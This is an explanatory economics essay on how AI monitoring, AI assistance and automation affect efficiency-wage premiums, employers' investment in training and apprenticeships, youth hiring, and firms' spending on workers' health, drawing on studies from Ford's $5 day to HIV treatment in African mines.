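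The $5 day is also hard to explain with Shapiro and Stiglitz's theory, because the assembly line made slacking easier to see, which should have lowered the necessary wage. Raff and Summers reply that slacking also did more damage on the line, because one idle man could hold up many others. In a later paper, *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988), Raff concluded that efficiency-wage theories explain the episode poorly. He argued instead that Ford was sharing his profits with workers who might otherwise have acted together against him. If so, Ford paid the $5 partly to keep peace with workers who could stop production, and he would not have needed to do so in a factory that could run without them.

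The program was best at protecting income. It also made dismissal somewhat fairer, because individual foremen could no longer fire people and a man who failed at one job could try others before losing his place. An employer who relies on the fear of dismissal has an interest in this fairness, because hard work no longer keeps a job safe if foremen fire people at random.

The higher wage did not slow the work or protect workers' privacy. Ford paid the bonus only to those whose home life satisfied him, and some 150 inspectors visited their houses to check for drinking, gambling and dirt. Workers came to resent this intrusion, according to *Ford's Five-Dollar Day*, an article from The Henry Ford, a museum that Ford founded, and the company had largely closed the inspectors' department by 1921. Most women were ineligible for the bonus. One historian's explanation is that they were already reliable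 and rarely changed jobs, so Ford had nothing to gain by paying them more.

### AI monitoring and pay

AI monitoring lowers the no-shirking wage only if it detects the kind of effort the employer wants. Software that counts keystrokes may overlook the effort of a careful worker who is thinking, and a lazy worker may easily fool it. Scientific American reports that the psychologist Cornelius König reviewed the research on electronic monitoring in 2025 and found little sign that it improved performance. AI that can assess the work itself might do better than the older tools examined in much of this research. For now, the jump in q from 5 to 20 is an assumption.

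Some evidence suggests that monitoring gets people to work longer. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used time diaries that about 124,000 Americans filled in between 2004 and 2023. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing its task descriptions with AI patents. When the pandemic moved office work home in 2020, working hours rose more in occupations more exposed to AI monitoring. They did not observe which employers had installed monitoring software, so other differences between the occupations could explain part of the result.

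Longer hours are consistent with the no-shirking formula, because an employer with better monitoring can demand more work without cutting pay. With q at 20, a firm that kept the wage at 19.05 could ask for effort of about 7.5 instead of 5. Workers would lose most of the premium even though their pay stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues find that hourly wages rise with an occupation's overall exposure to AI, which includes AI that makes people more productive. They also find that satisfaction with work-life balance declines, and that hours increase most where workers have little bargaining power.

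Some companies use the same data to set each person's pay. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* describes this practice, which it calls surveillance pay, among ride-hail and food-delivery workers. Studies of these workers since 2016 have consistently linked it to low and erratic incomes and to more stress and injuries. A company whose app records every trip can pay by the trip, so it doesn't need a wage premium to stop drivers from idling between customers. But these jobs never paid much of a premium, so they are better evidence of what work without one can be like than of what happens when an ordinary employer introduces AI monitoring.

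Firms may also monitor workers more than is good for the economy as a whole. In one version of Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, each firm treats closer monitoring as its only way to stop shirking and ignores how its hiring affects discipline at other firms. Firms therefore spend too much on monitoring, and taxing it would leave people better off on average.

A firm that supervises its workers closely can lose their goodwill, which may matter a good deal while it is still introducing AI. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers, half of them senior executives, in which 29 percent of employees said they had actively sabotaged their company's AI strategy. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, helped run the survey. The figure doesn't show that low pay or surveillance caused the sabotage, but it does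 suggest that many firms still depend on the cooperation of people who may expect to lose from AI.

### When passable work becomes cheap

AI can also remove the premium by helping workers do their jobs. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, consider work in which the firm sees the result but not how careful the worker was. Careful work always succeeds, but careless work also succeeds with probability p, so a good result doesn't prove that the worker took care. The firm can reward success, but it can't punish failure beyond paying nothing.

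Suppose a success is worth 14 to the firm and a failure is worth nothing. Careful work always succeeds, and careless work succeeds half the time. The worker would need 5 to make up for the effort of careful work and 2 for careless work. The worker's *outside option*, what they would have without this job, is worth 0. If the firm pays 6 for a success, careful work leaves the worker with 6 − 5 = 1, and careless work leaves an average of 3 − 2 = 1. With any lower payment, the worker would do better by being careless. Fahn and colleagues call the job that pays 6 for a success a good job, and the firm earns 14 − 6 = 8 from it. If the firm instead offered a bad job, accepting careless work and paying a flat 2, it would earn an average of only 7 − 2 = 5.

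Now AI reduces the worker's cost of careful work to 4.5 and of careless work to 0.5. At the old payment of 6, the worker does better by being careless, keeping 2.5 on average instead of 1.5. The firm has to pay 8 to get careful work.

| Job | Wage | Firm's profit | Worker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good job before AI | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Bad job before AI | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Good job with AI | 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
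| Bad job with AI | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

The firm switches to the bad job, and both sides end up worse off even though the tool makes every kind of work easier. The firm's profit falls from 8 to 6.5, the worker's gain falls from 1 to 0, and half of the work now fails.

A firm that foresaw this would keep the tool out if it could. Fahn and colleagues point out that workers can often use a chatbot without their employer's knowledge, and that each worker gains from using one at any given wage. The firm can then only adjust the job. In a larger version of the model, lower profits also lead firms to advertise fewer jobs. Having fewer openings weakens workers' outside options and makes bad jobs more attractive to firms.

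Small changes to the example reverse the outcome. If a success were worth 16, the firm would keep the good job and pay 8 for it, and the worker's gain would rise from 1 to 3.5. AI could make a worker's care more valuable to protect in this way. A better outside option has a similar effect. If it were worth 1 instead of 0, the firm would have to pay 1.5 for careless work and earn 5.5 from a bad job, so it would return to the good job and earn 6. The worker would end up with 3.5, far more than the improvement in the outside option. In this model, unemployment benefits can preserve good jobs as well as help people who are out of work.

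Better monitoring would not bring back the worker's gain. If the firm could see whether the worker was taking care, it would require care and pay 4.5. Profit would rise to 9.5, but the worker would be no better off than with the outside option. AI can leave the worker without a premium either by assisting with the work, which makes effort harder to infer from results, or by monitoring it, which makes effort easier to see.

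The model depends on AI reducing the cost of passable work by more than the cost of careful work. Fahn and colleagues base this on studies of writing, customer support and similar tasks, in which AI helped the weaker workers most. This evidence is indirect because the studies compare different people, while the model is about one person deciding how much care to take. AI that is good at checking details could reduce the cost of careful work by more. If the cost of careful work in the example fell to 3 and the cost of passable work fell to 1.5, the firm would keep the careful job but would have to pay only 3, and the worker would still gain nothing. Fahn and colleagues do not test the model with data, but they suggest looking for falling bonuses and narrower pay gaps among people whose tasks appear unchanged.

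### Why firms automate the jobs that pay a premium

Even at an efficiency wage, a worker may cost more than a machine. Firms pay the premium over the market wage so that workers don't shirk, quit or resent their pay. Machines don't need this incentive, so a firm that automates a job saves the premium along with the rest of the wage. The premium makes the job better for the worker, but it also makes automating the job more profitable for the firm.

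*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) explains how above-market wages can lead a firm to automate a job even when this makes the economy worse off. Suppose a job pays $27 an hour to someone who could produce and earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the work for $25. The firm saves $2 an hour by buying the machine. But the economy loses $5 an hour, because it spends $25 on the machine to free a worker who then produces only $20. Without the $7 premium, the firm would keep the worker.

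To measure how often this happened, they divided the American workforce into 500 groups by education, gender, age, ethnicity and immigrant status. For each group, they estimated the share of its work that firms automated between 1980 and 2016. The estimate is based on which industries the group worked in, how much of its work was routine, and how much robots, software and specialized machinery had reduced labor's share of income in those industries.

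One way Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for lost rents was to compare wage losses within groups of workers. If automation only reduced demand for a group's labor, wages should fall by about the same proportion at every level of the group. If firms were also eliminating the jobs that paid a premium, the group's better-paid members should lose more. For every additional 10 percent of a group's work that firms automated, wages near the bottom of the group fell by about 16 percent relative to other groups, while wages between the 70th and 90th percentiles fell by 25 to 30 percent. Wages at the very top fell about as much as those at the bottom, which the theory predicts if machines still couldn't do some of the best-paid jobs.

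The second method tracked where people worked. Groups with more automation moved out of industries and occupations that pay similar people unusually well, and out of jobs that people rarely quit. The low quit rates suggest that the high wages were not just compensation for unpleasant work, since people have less reason to keep such jobs. The various measures imply that the automated jobs had paid 19 to 45 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere, with a central estimate of 35 percent. Lost rents account for about a fifth of the relative fall in wages among the groups most exposed to automation.

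Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that automation saved enough to raise productivity by 3 percent over the whole period, but that eliminating these jobs canceled 60 to 90 percent of the gain. This estimate is less certain than the wage results because it applies a figure for the savings from industrial robots to every kind of automation and assumes that premiums don't adjust when a machine becomes available. If workers could keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, firms would automate fewer jobs. But where firms pay the premium to prevent shirking, cutting it would defeat its purpose. Some of the premiums came from union bargaining, licensing rules or custom, so the estimates do not measure efficiency wages alone.

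The data end in 2016 and cover robots and conventional software. The loss of rents seems to have been greatest early in the period, as we would expect if firms automated the jobs with the highest premiums first. Those jobs were mostly routine. AI can now do a lot of work that earlier machines could not, including jobs whose premiums survived because no machine could do them.

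## Employers' investment in workers' skills

Employers also pay to improve what their workers can do. They run courses, take on apprentices, and give experienced staff time to teach beginners. Economists call the skills, knowledge and health that make a person more productive *human capital*. Workers benefit from new skills long after the training ends, because they can usually earn more and have more employers to choose from.

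That freedom to leave makes the employer's spending hard to explain. In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker distinguished *specific* skills, which are useful to one employer, from *general* skills, which are useful to many. A firm can profit from teaching specific skills because no rival will pay extra for them. But if employers compete freely for workers, a rival will offer a worker the full value of a new general skill. The firm that paid for the training must then match the offer or lose the worker, and either way it doesn't get its money back. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay in the newsletter Silicon Continent, gives the example of Goldman spending millions on training analysts whom JPMorgan could later hire. Becker concluded that workers would pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting low wages while they learned.

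Many firms pay for general skills anyway. In the late 1990s, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained this by dropping the assumption of free competition. Suppose a worker with an amount of training τ produces f(τ) and earns w(τ), and the training costs the firm c(τ). The firm profits from a little more training as long as

f′(τ) − w′(τ) > c′(τ)

The left side is the extra output minus the extra pay. In Becker's market, pay rises exactly as fast as output, so the left side is zero and the firm won't pay for any training. If pay rises more slowly than output, the firm keeps part of the return. This can happen because changing jobs is difficult, because unions and minimum wages raise the pay of unskilled workers, or because other employers don't know how good a worker is.

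Acemoglu and Pischke tested the last of these explanations in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), using data on German apprentices. German firms teach apprentices largely general skills, and many firms, especially large ones, spend more on the training than the apprentices' work brings in. During the training, the firm learns which apprentices are good and tries to keep them. Other employers therefore suspect that anyone who leaves is a weaker worker, and make low offers. The firm can then keep good workers while paying them less than their work is worth.

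Unlike with other leavers, employers knew that young men who left for compulsory military service had not left for lack of ability. The theory predicts that these men would later earn more than other leavers, and even more than those who stayed, and the data supported this. If their skills had been useful only at the firm that trained them, leaving should have lowered their pay. The result comes from one country with strong unions, so it doesn't show how much the same mechanism matters elsewhere.

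### When skill adds less

Suppose training a worker costs a firm 10, raises the worker's output by 30 and raises the wage by 12. The firm gains 30 − 12 − 10 = 8. Now suppose AI can do part of the trained work, so the skill adds only 20. If the wage still rises by 12, the firm loses 2 by training the worker (20 − 12 − 10 = −2).

| Situation | Extra output | Extra pay | Cost of training | Firm's net gain |
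|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| With AI, same pay rise | 20 | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| With AI, smaller pay rise | 20 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

In the last row, other employers have the same AI and so offer less for the skill. The firm still trains workers, but it gains much less from doing so than before. AI can therefore reduce the value of a skill by a third without ending the training, if pay adjusts.

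AI can also change how much of the return on training the firm keeps. Fahn and colleagues cite research showing that cover letters reveal less about applicants now that AI helps to write them. If other employers find it harder to judge a worker, Acemoglu and Pischke's theory implies that the current employer gains more from training. AI that tested applicants' skills accurately would have the opposite effect.

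### The work that pays for apprenticeship

The simple work that many beginners do covers the cost of their training. According to Silicon Continent, a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts, so it can recover its training costs before associates leave. AI now does a growing share of this work.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models how AI affects the bargain between a junior and a senior. The junior has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the senior teaches slowly while the junior works for less than the work is worth.

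A simplified version of the model shows how slowly the senior can train the junior. Suppose a junior with skill x produces x thousand dollars a year and could earn that much elsewhere, but works for the senior without pay until fully trained. At an interest rate of r, leaving with skill x is worth x/r thousand dollars. The junior will stay only if this value grows at least as fast as money in the bank, so the senior has to raise the junior's skill at a rate of at least r.

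If the junior starts at skill s and full skill is H, training lasts ln(H/s)/r years. In today's money, the junior's work during that time is worth s × ln(H/s)/r to the senior. This is highest when s = H/e, where e is Euler's number, about 2.72, so the senior does best by teaching a little over a third of the trade at once and the rest over 1/r years.

Suppose AI can do everything that someone with skill a can do. A junior below that level produces nothing of value, so the senior has to bring the junior up to a at the start. If a is below H/e, this changes nothing, because the senior would have started the junior at a higher level anyway. If a is above H/e, the senior has less knowledge left to trade for the junior's work. A revised version of *Training in the Age of AI* calls H/a the *expertise leverage ratio*. When this ratio is above e, taking on a junior is guaranteed to be at least as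 profitable as before AI.

The table uses invented figures in thousands of dollars and an interest rate of 20 percent.

| Situation | Skill AI can match (a) | Full skill (H) | Years of training | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 100 | 5.0 | 184 |
| AI does the basic work | 60 | 100 | 2.6 | 153 |
| AI does most of the work | 80 | 100 | 1.1 | 89 |
| AI does the basic work and helps experts | 60 | 200 | 5.0 | 368 |

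In this example, juniors who still find a place reach full pay in 2.6 years instead of five when AI does the basic work, because the senior has less to hold back. But recruiting and teaching a junior also costs the senior something. If it costs 100, the senior stops taking juniors when AI can do most of the work.

In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between the floor and the ceiling of an apprenticeship. Better AI always raises the floor, but it raises the ceiling only if experts can still add something to what AI does alone. Rayo suggests juniors could agree to work for lower pay after their training, or governments could offer grants or loans. The first remedy needs an enforceable contract, which is hard to arrange when the skill is general. Universities could also bring students above the floor before they start work, which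 would move the cost of basic training from employers to students and taxpayers.

### Learning from weaker mentors

Even if firms keep hiring the same number of beginners, those beginners may learn less. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) studies *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by working beside an expert and can't easily write down. In Ide's model, each beginner works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert.

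Suppose there are 40 juniors and ten leading experts, who have a skill of 100. Each expert needs four juniors, so every junior learns from a leading expert. If AI takes over some of the routine work, each leading expert needs only three. The other ten juniors go to experts with a skill of 60, who could not previously afford to hire anyone. Output rises at once because more experts are working and machines do the routine tasks better. The number of entry-level jobs hasn't changed, but the next generation's average skill is 90 instead of 100.

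The ten displaced juniors would gladly have paid to stay with better mentors, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future skill because a lender can't seize it. Even if they work for free, they can offer only their labor, which AI has made less useful. The leading experts ignore the future income their teaching would have created because they receive none of it. In Ide's model, the lost training can make automation harmful overall once the losses of later generations are included.

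The result reverses if AI saves the experts enough time. If each could run two teams of three, they would have room for 60 juniors, so more people could learn from them. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but direct evidence on who now learns from whom is limited to anecdotal reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

### Losing skill by relying on AI

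A worker with a good mentor may still learn little if AI does the tasks the worker would have practiced on. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models workers who decide how much of their work to give to AI. In the model, the best way to do the job keeps changing, so old knowledge loses value. Workers who do the work themselves get detailed feedback and keep up, while those who delegate it learn much more slowly.

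Workers who have lost too much of a skill may not benefit enough from relearning it. For example, a worker with 15 years left to work might lose 20 units of output a year while relearning and gain 5 a year afterward. If relearning took two years, the worker would lose 40 units and gain 65, but if it took five, the worker would lose 100 and gain 50, and so would keep relying on AI. In Cai's model, workers above a certain level of skill become experts, and those below it stay dependent on AI. Recent graduates are at particular risk of staying dependent because they start with little skill.

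Cai cites several studies in which people learned less or performed worse after using AI. In one, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI scored 50 percent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for the others. In another, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28 percent before the introduction to 22 percent after it, though a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Neither study followed people for long enough to show that they were trapped.

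Cai also argues that workers use AI too much from society's point of view, because AI learns from what skilled people do, and workers who copy its answers give it nothing new to learn from. In the version of the model where everyone starts with the lowest skill, cutting the average intensity of AI use from 0.88 to 0.39 would eventually raise people's lifetime welfare by 11.8 percent. Counting the output lost while people rebuild their skills reduces that gain to about 0.3 percent. The argument depends on AI continuing to need human examples, and Cai accepts that it needs them less where a computer can check the answer, as in formal mathematics.

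The trap reduces an employer's return on training, since there is little point in teaching someone a task that they will then give to AI. A firm could make beginners practice without AI. But it would then face Becker's problem again, because it would lose output now to build a general skill that the worker could take elsewhere.

### Training for work that AI may soon do

Firms may stop training people for a task before AI can do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this *anticipatory disinvestment*. When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to develop the human skill and more reason to spend on AI. The paper argues that this makes AI more likely to take over the task, which further reduces the reason to train people. It offers no data on how often this happens.

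In the earlier example, suppose the training costs 10 now and the firm's share of the return, 18, comes in at 3 a year for six years. If the firm expects AI to make the skill worthless in three years, it expects to get back only 9, so it won't train anyone today.

However, training stops paying only when the firm is at least 89 percent sure that AI will arrive after three years. If there is an even chance that AI arrives then and an even chance that the skill keeps its value for all six years, the expected return is 13.5, and training still pays. Long training is more vulnerable because more of its return comes late. If many firms stop training and AI turns out to be slower than they expected, skilled workers become scarce and training becomes more valuable, so the cycle can correct itself.

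### What has happened to young workers

If AI is taking over the work that paid for training, firms should be hiring fewer beginners in the occupations where AI can do the most tasks. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this decline in US payroll records from ADP. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, in firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do.

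Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, a gap that had been 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, which makes a general slump in these occupations a less likely explanation. The gap came from reduced hiring, and young workers already in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them.

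Base pay barely changed, even as the number of jobs fell. In Becker's account, beginners whose work had become less useful could offer to work for less in exchange for training. The stable pay suggests that workers and employers are making few such bargains, though it doesn't show why.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for caution. In one regression, young people's employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. The difference falls to 9 points after accounting for the share of workers with a college education, and to 8 after also accounting for interest rates and remote work. The 8-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Education could be a rival explanation or part of how AI affects employment, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge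 that colleges teach. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

Remote work is another possible explanation. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research suggesting that remote work weakens employers' incentives to hire young people. This is plausible because beginners are harder to teach remotely. But accounting for remote work alone reduces the American estimate only from 18 points to 15.

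French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026), a study for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI could do or assist with more of the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. As in the United States, fewer people were also leaving their jobs. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. According to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate, so the effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate.

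In Canada, however, a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. CSLS's *The Weakest Link*, a report on young Canadians' job prospects, attributes part of the decline to the slowing economy. Mehdi and Frenette's (2026) *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* also names recent trade tensions and rapid population changes as possible causes. AI could still have added to the effects of a slowdown that hurts all beginners, but the Canadian results make it risky to attribute the whole fall in youth hiring to AI.

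Hiring is also an indirect measure of training. A firm might hire fewer beginners but teach each of them more, or hire as many as before but leave them to learn from a chatbot. Training budgets, or the hours senior staff spend teaching, would be a better test of whether employers are investing less in skills.

### When AI makes training more worthwhile

AI can also raise the value of expertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on how people use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to separate occupations where people mostly ask it to do a task from those where they mostly ask it for help. Young people's employment fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. This suggests that AI can complement experience. However, a firm that wants more experience may hire experienced people, and it has reason to train beginners only if experienced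 workers become scarce or expensive.

Wong (2026) reports in *The Skill Content of AI* that IKEA introduced a chatbot in 2021 that was handling about 47 percent of customers' inquiries within two years. The company retrained 8,500 call-center workers to advise customers on interior design remotely, and the new service brought in about €1.3 billion. That is roughly €150,000 in revenue per retrained worker, but it doesn't show how much profit the training produced, and some customers might have bought the furniture without advice.

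Wong argues that AI cannot replace skills that come from personal experience, such as noticing that a student has stopped listening, because no training data contain that experience. As AI takes over other work, these skills should become more valuable. Wong's model assumes that AI can never acquire them, but Wong's own data show that some skills in dealing with people, including persuasion and negotiation, depend partly on language, which AI handles well. Even if Wong is right, employers may not pay for the training, because skill with people is useful to many firms, and if wages for it rise as fast as its value, workers receive the whole return.

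Cheaper training would help employers more directly. In the earlier example, training became unprofitable when AI reduced the value of the skill to 20. If AI also cut the cost of training from 10 to 5, the firm would gain 20 − 12 − 5 = 3 and would still train the worker.

Some evidence suggests that AI can teach well. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more in less time than students in an interactive class. The tutor made them work through the reasoning instead of giving them the answer. But the researchers tested the students straight after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered later. The paper also describes a concern in medicine about *never-skilling*, where trainees who use AI from the start never develop a skill.

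AI can also coach people while they work. The Slow Panic's blog post *The Apprenticeship Cliff* describes an experiment in which AI suggested what human tutors might say next, such as a guiding question. Their students became more likely to master the topic, and the gains were largest for the lowest-rated tutors. An employer would have to take the AI away for a while to find out whether those tutors had learned to teach better or still needed its suggestions.

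## Workers' health and the cost of replacing them

An employer that has paid to train someone loses the benefit of that training if the person falls ill or dies. It loses some output each day the worker is absent. If the worker never comes back, it also bears the *replacement cost*, which is what it loses by having to replace the worker with another person or a machine. A firm interested only in profit will spend on its workers' health as long as the spending reduces its losses by more than it costs.

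Suppose a clinic lowers the yearly chance that a worker dies or becomes too ill to work from 5 percent to 3 percent, and also prevents two days of absence a year. If replacing the worker costs $20,000 and each missed day costs $100, the clinic is worth $400 + $200 = $600 a year per worker to the firm. If replacement costs only $5,000, the clinic is worth $300. If a machine can also cover the missed days, so that each costs the firm only $20, the clinic is worth $140 to the firm, even though it helps the worker as much as in the other two cases.

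### Malaria and HIV in the mines

Some of the best evidence that company medicine can be profitable comes from African mines. In colonial Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, four copper mines paid for malaria control for about 20 years, mainly by clearing mosquito breeding sites. According to *The Role of the Private Sector in Supporting Malaria Control*, the rate of new cases fell by 50 to 75 percent in the first three years.

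The programs prevented an estimated 14,000 deaths and 940,000 lost shifts. They cost about $11.2 million in 1995 dollars but saved only about $6.5 million in treatment and absences. If they were profitable overall, it was because healthier towns attracted migrant workers and let the mines keep running. The mines earned about $7.1 billion in revenue from copper over the period, so extra profit equal to 0.1% of that revenue would have more than covered the shortfall of about $4.7 million.

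*Malaria control by residual insecticide spraying in Chingola and Chililabombwe* (Sharp, van Wyk and colleagues, 2002) describes two Zambian mining towns where companies and the towns themselves had kept malaria down before 1980 by spraying houses every year. The protection did not last, and cases rose from as few as 20 per 1,000 people a year in the 1970s to 68 in 2000. Copper prices were low for much of that time, which would have reduced the value of a healthy miner, but drug-resistant malaria and Zambia's wider economic troubles could also explain the increase.

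HIV gave employers a harder choice, because treatment lasts for life. In 1999, 28 percent of the workers at Debswana, a diamond company in Botswana, had the virus. In 2001 the company began offering free antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from destroying the immune system. Habyarimana, Mbakile and Pop-Eleches (2010), in *The Impact of HIV/AIDS and ARV Treatment on Worker Absenteeism*, matched the program's medical records with the company's absence records. Workers missed about 20 days through illness in the year before they started the drugs, including five in the last month. Within a year of starting, their absences fell sharply, and for the next three years they missed about as little work as their colleagues. The comparison probably understates the benefit, since many of these workers would have died without the drugs.

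Habyarimana and colleagues also worked out when a profit-seeking firm would pay for treatment instead of hiring someone new. If the drugs fully restore a worker's productivity, the most the firm will pay per year is

c* = (θₑ − θₙ) × (r + b + ρ)/(r + b + ρ + μ)

Here θₑ is the firm's yearly profit on an experienced worker (output minus pay), and θₙ is its yearly profit on a recruit. Recruits become fully productive at a rate of μ a year, workers fall ill at a rate of ρ and leave for other reasons at a rate of b, and r is the interest rate. In an early draft, the researchers set r at 0.08, b at 0.14, ρ at 0.06 and μ at 0.1, which makes the fraction 0.74. If an experienced worker brings in $1,000 a year more profit than a recruit, the firm will pay up to $737 a year to treat that worker. If recruits learn five times as fast, it will pay only $359. Treatment in East Africa cost about $360 a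 year at the time, so faster learning alone would have been enough to make the firm stop paying for it.

The rule depends on how much profit the firm makes from a worker. If pay rises with experience as fast as output does, the firm makes no more from an experienced worker than from a recruit, so it has no reason to treat the experienced worker. In Becker's theory, firms refuse to pay for general training for the same reason. Habyarimana and colleagues estimated that a typical African manufacturer would recover only 8 to 22 percent of the cost of treatment. Debswana provided treatment anyway, but Botswana's government owned half of the company and had other reasons to keep people alive.

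The calculation looks better in mining. Jockers, Langlotz and colleagues (2021), in *HIV treatment and worker absenteeism*, studied 1,924 workers with HIV at a large mining company in South Africa. They used changes in the official guidelines on who should get treatment to separate its effect from that of workers' initial health. After 18 months, treatment had reduced absence by about one day per worker per month. At mining wages in several African countries, this saving alone exceeded the cost of treatment.

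Meyer-Rath, Pienaar and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Company-Level ART Provision to a Mining Workforce*, counted a wider range of savings at a South African coal company with about 9,000 workers. They modeled the company's costs from 2003 to 2022 and estimated that treating workers with HIV would save it about $950,000 a year, after subtracting the treatment's cost of roughly $1 million a year.

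| Where the company saved money | Saving per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Death and disability benefits | $1.06 million | 52% |
| Other medical care | $0.57 million | 27% |
| Absence | $0.25 million | 12% |
| Recruitment and training | $0.19 million | 9% |

Avoiding the expense of finding and training new workers made up less than a tenth of the savings. Most of the company's financial interest in keeping workers alive came from its promise to pay three years' salary if they died or became too ill to work. When Meyer-Rath and colleagues assumed that the company owed no such benefits, treatment cost it slightly more than it saved over the 20 years. A contract can therefore give an employer a financial reason to protect people who are easy to replace, as long as the employer can't get out of the contract.

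### Passing the cost of illness to others

In *Shifting the burden*, Rosen and Simon collected evidence, mostly from South Africa around 2000, that firms were moving the costs of AIDS onto families and the state. In one survey of 56 large employers, 44 had changed their health benefits in the previous two years, mainly by making workers pay more or by capping what the company paid. One large employer's in-house insurer lowered its limit on HIV claims from 100,000 rand per family in 1997 to 15,000 in 1999.

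Pensions changed in a similar way. Older plans gave the spouse of a worker who died an income for life, while newer ones gave the family only what the worker and the company had paid in, which was very little if the worker died young. The newer plans' share of retirement funds rose from 26 percent in 1992 to 71 percent in 2000.

Firms could also employ fewer permanent workers. At one company that Rosen and Simon examined, the family of a low-skilled permanent employee who died received about 120,000 rand plus the worker's retirement savings, while a casual worker's family received nothing. The company was planning to use more casual or contract labor. Some firms tried to avoid employing people with HIV. A textile firm in Nigeria secretly tested its workers for the virus during routine tuberculosis checks, then dismissed those who had it without telling them why.

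AIDS did not cause all of these changes. Labor unions had asked for the newer pension plans before the epidemic, and South African firms also faced foreign competition and new labor laws. In a survey of 325 large manufacturers, about 40 percent said they had responded to those laws by hiring fewer people, using more temporary workers or buying more machinery. Rosen and Simon accept that many firms would have made the same changes without AIDS. But the motive hardly matters to a family that loses its health insurance during an epidemic. Firms chose these changes because they could operate without some of the obligations that had made illness expensive to them.

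Employers in Tanzania gave a more favorable account in interviews for *A win-win scenario?*, a 2022 study. They reported few examples of shifting the burden. Three did test applicants for HIV, but said they did so to provide support or arrange insurance. Employers have a reason to make their own conduct look good, so their accounts are weaker evidence than the changes in benefits.

### Wellness programs in the United States

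American employers often pay for their workers' health insurance, so they could gain from having healthier workers even if output stayed the same. In 2018 more than 80 percent of large firms offered a wellness program, according to J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States*. These programs typically combine health checks with classes on exercise, diet or stress. Earlier studies had reported large savings, but most compared workers who joined with workers who didn't, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

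Jones, Molitor and Reif, in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, avoided this problem with a randomized trial at the University of Illinois. They randomly selected 3,300 of 4,834 employees and invited them to join a two-year program with paid time off and rewards of up to $650. Up to 30 months after the start, the program had no significant effect on medical spending, sick leave, hours, pay or promotion. The estimates were precise enough to rule out 84 percent of the effects on spending and absence reported in earlier research. When Jones and colleagues instead compared participants with nonparticipants, they found favorable effects like those in the older studies.

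A second trial tested a wellness program at BJ's Wholesale Club, a warehouse store chain whose full-time workers earned about $25,000 a year on average. For *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019), Song and Baicker randomly assigned the program to 20 of 160 worksites. After 18 months, 70 percent of workers at those sites said they exercised regularly, compared with 62 percent elsewhere, and more said they were managing their weight. Their blood pressure, cholesterol and weight were no better than other workers', and the program had no significant effect on medical spending, absence or performance. BenefitsPRO's *Wellness program study shows mixed findings after three years* (2021) reports much the same results at the end of the trial.

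The programs did not make workers measurably healthier, so we cannot use the trials to judge how better health would have affected output, or to conclude that workers' health is worthless to employers. Giving someone a $25 gift card for finishing a nutrition course is also very different from treating a deadly disease, and workers in the BJ's trial completed only 1.3 of the eight courses on average.

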